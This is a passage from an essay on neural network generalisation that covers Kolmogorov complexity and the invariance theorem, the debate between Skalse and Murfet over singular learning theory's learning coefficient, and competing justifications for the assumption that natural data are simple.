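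Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but the usual reply is that the invariance theorem limits this dependence. A compiler can translate programs from one language into another, so the complexity changes by at most the compiler's length. Wilson estimates this at kilobytes or less, which is negligible beside the terabytes of text used to train a language model. It matters more for smaller datasets. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels take up only about 21 kilobytes, and adding one kilobyte to a network's 3,200-bit description raises the bound on its generalisation gap from 15 to 28 percentage points. For seven-input parity, the complete list of outputs takes 16 bytes, so the choice of language could matter more than everything else.

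The theorem also covers only languages that can express every program, and a fixed-size network cannot. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, which prevents them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well.

### The dispute over singular learning theory

A similar argument took place over singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's branch of Bayesian statistics. It concerns models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Daniel Murfet explains its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, in a podcast interview, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024). If the loss rises quadratically with each of ten parameters, λ is 5. If two of the ten can change without affecting the loss, λ is 4. With *n* examples, the Bayesian prediction error exceeds its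 minimum by about λ/*n*, so redundancy lowers the error.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that a function with a low λ need not be simple. Skalse gives the example of a polynomial whose coefficients are set by products of a model's 15 parameters. The products are arranged so that a complicated curve has more redundancy than a simpler function that fits the same data. The model meets the theory's assumptions, but with little data it should favour the complicated curve and generalise badly. Skalse therefore argues that the mathematics does not explain generalisation without the further assumption that functions with more redundancy are simpler in neural networks.

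In reply, Murfet distinguished how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all from why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first question, apart from some open technical problems. On the second, he agreed that the theory only reduces the problem to explaining why λ and related quantities are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse agreed that this described the criticism accurately.

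Others objected that the polynomial was pathological. Skalse agreed and thought a low λ probably does go with simplicity in real networks, but said this needs a separate argument. One commenter sketched one. If a small network generates the data, a larger network can reproduce it with redundant units, which lowers λ. Skalse answered that this assumes the data match the network's inductive bias. Madhow and Wang's theorem has the same limitation, since it helps only when a small network can reproduce the target.

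Urdshals (2025) later strengthened the link between λ and compression by proving, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, that the length of a certain code for a network and its data depends on λ when there are many examples. This makes λ a more plausible measure of complexity, but does not explain why natural data allow a low value. In the interview with Filan, Murfet says that nobody has systematically connected the theory's Bayesian error to the test error of a network trained with SGD.

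Skalse prefers to explain generalisation by the prior over functions and the similarity between SGD and random sampling, but this explanation has the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. When a commenter asked what connects low Kolmogorov complexity to low test error, Skalse replied that real problems tend to have simple targets, and that this is "not something that can be established mathematically".

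Skalse also guesses that fully connected networks are biased towards functions that small Boolean circuits can compute. Parity is an awkward case for this guess because a circuit for seven-input parity needs only six XOR gates, each of which outputs whether its two inputs differ. Six is the minimum number of two-input gates for any function that depends on all seven inputs. Parity needs more gates if the circuit may contain only AND, OR and NOT gates, so this measure also depends on the choice of language.

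### Where the assumption could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the assumption that simple functions suit the data, and endorse none of them. The boldest is to claim that the world itself is simple. They discuss the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's proposal to accept, as a basic principle of reasoning without deeper justification, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, but they find it unhelpful here. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but explaining that success by the world's simplicity requires independent support for the claim. The claim is also too vague, because a world full of parity-like rules would be hard for a network to learn even though a programmer would consider it simple.

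People may also make the data simple by deciding what to record, how to classify it and which examples to keep. The network must still find the patterns itself, since an image classifier, for example, receives only raw pixel values. CIFAR-10 fits this explanation fairly well, because people chose ten distinct classes and pictures that clearly belong to them. Text from the internet fits it less well, because developers collect it in bulk and do little to organise it. The running-parity example shows that the choice of encoding can make a hard task easy, but nobody has measured how much of networks' success comes from such choices.

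The most modest option is to justify the assumption separately for each domain. Batterman and Woodward do this for photographs. They think networks are well suited to exploit the correlations between pixels. Experiments by Teney and colleagues also support this approach, because ReLU's bias towards simple functions was close to ideal for classifying images but harmful for modular arithmetic and many tabular datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach something of a retreat, because it means giving up hope of a general principle like the classical one.

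Some domains may share a bias, however. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers have replaced specialised designs for images, text and much else, which would be surprising if every domain needed its own bias. Transformers adapted to one language or code dataset generally worked about as well on others, while those adapted to an algorithmic task seldom helped on another. A shared bias may therefore suit a large group of natural datasets without suiting every task that has a short description.

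Claims about particular domains are also easier to test. If networks succeed on photographs because of correlations between pixels, they should do worse when an experimenter removes those correlations while keeping the architecture, number of examples and training the same. A general claim that the data are simple yields no such prediction until someone specifies how to measure simplicity.
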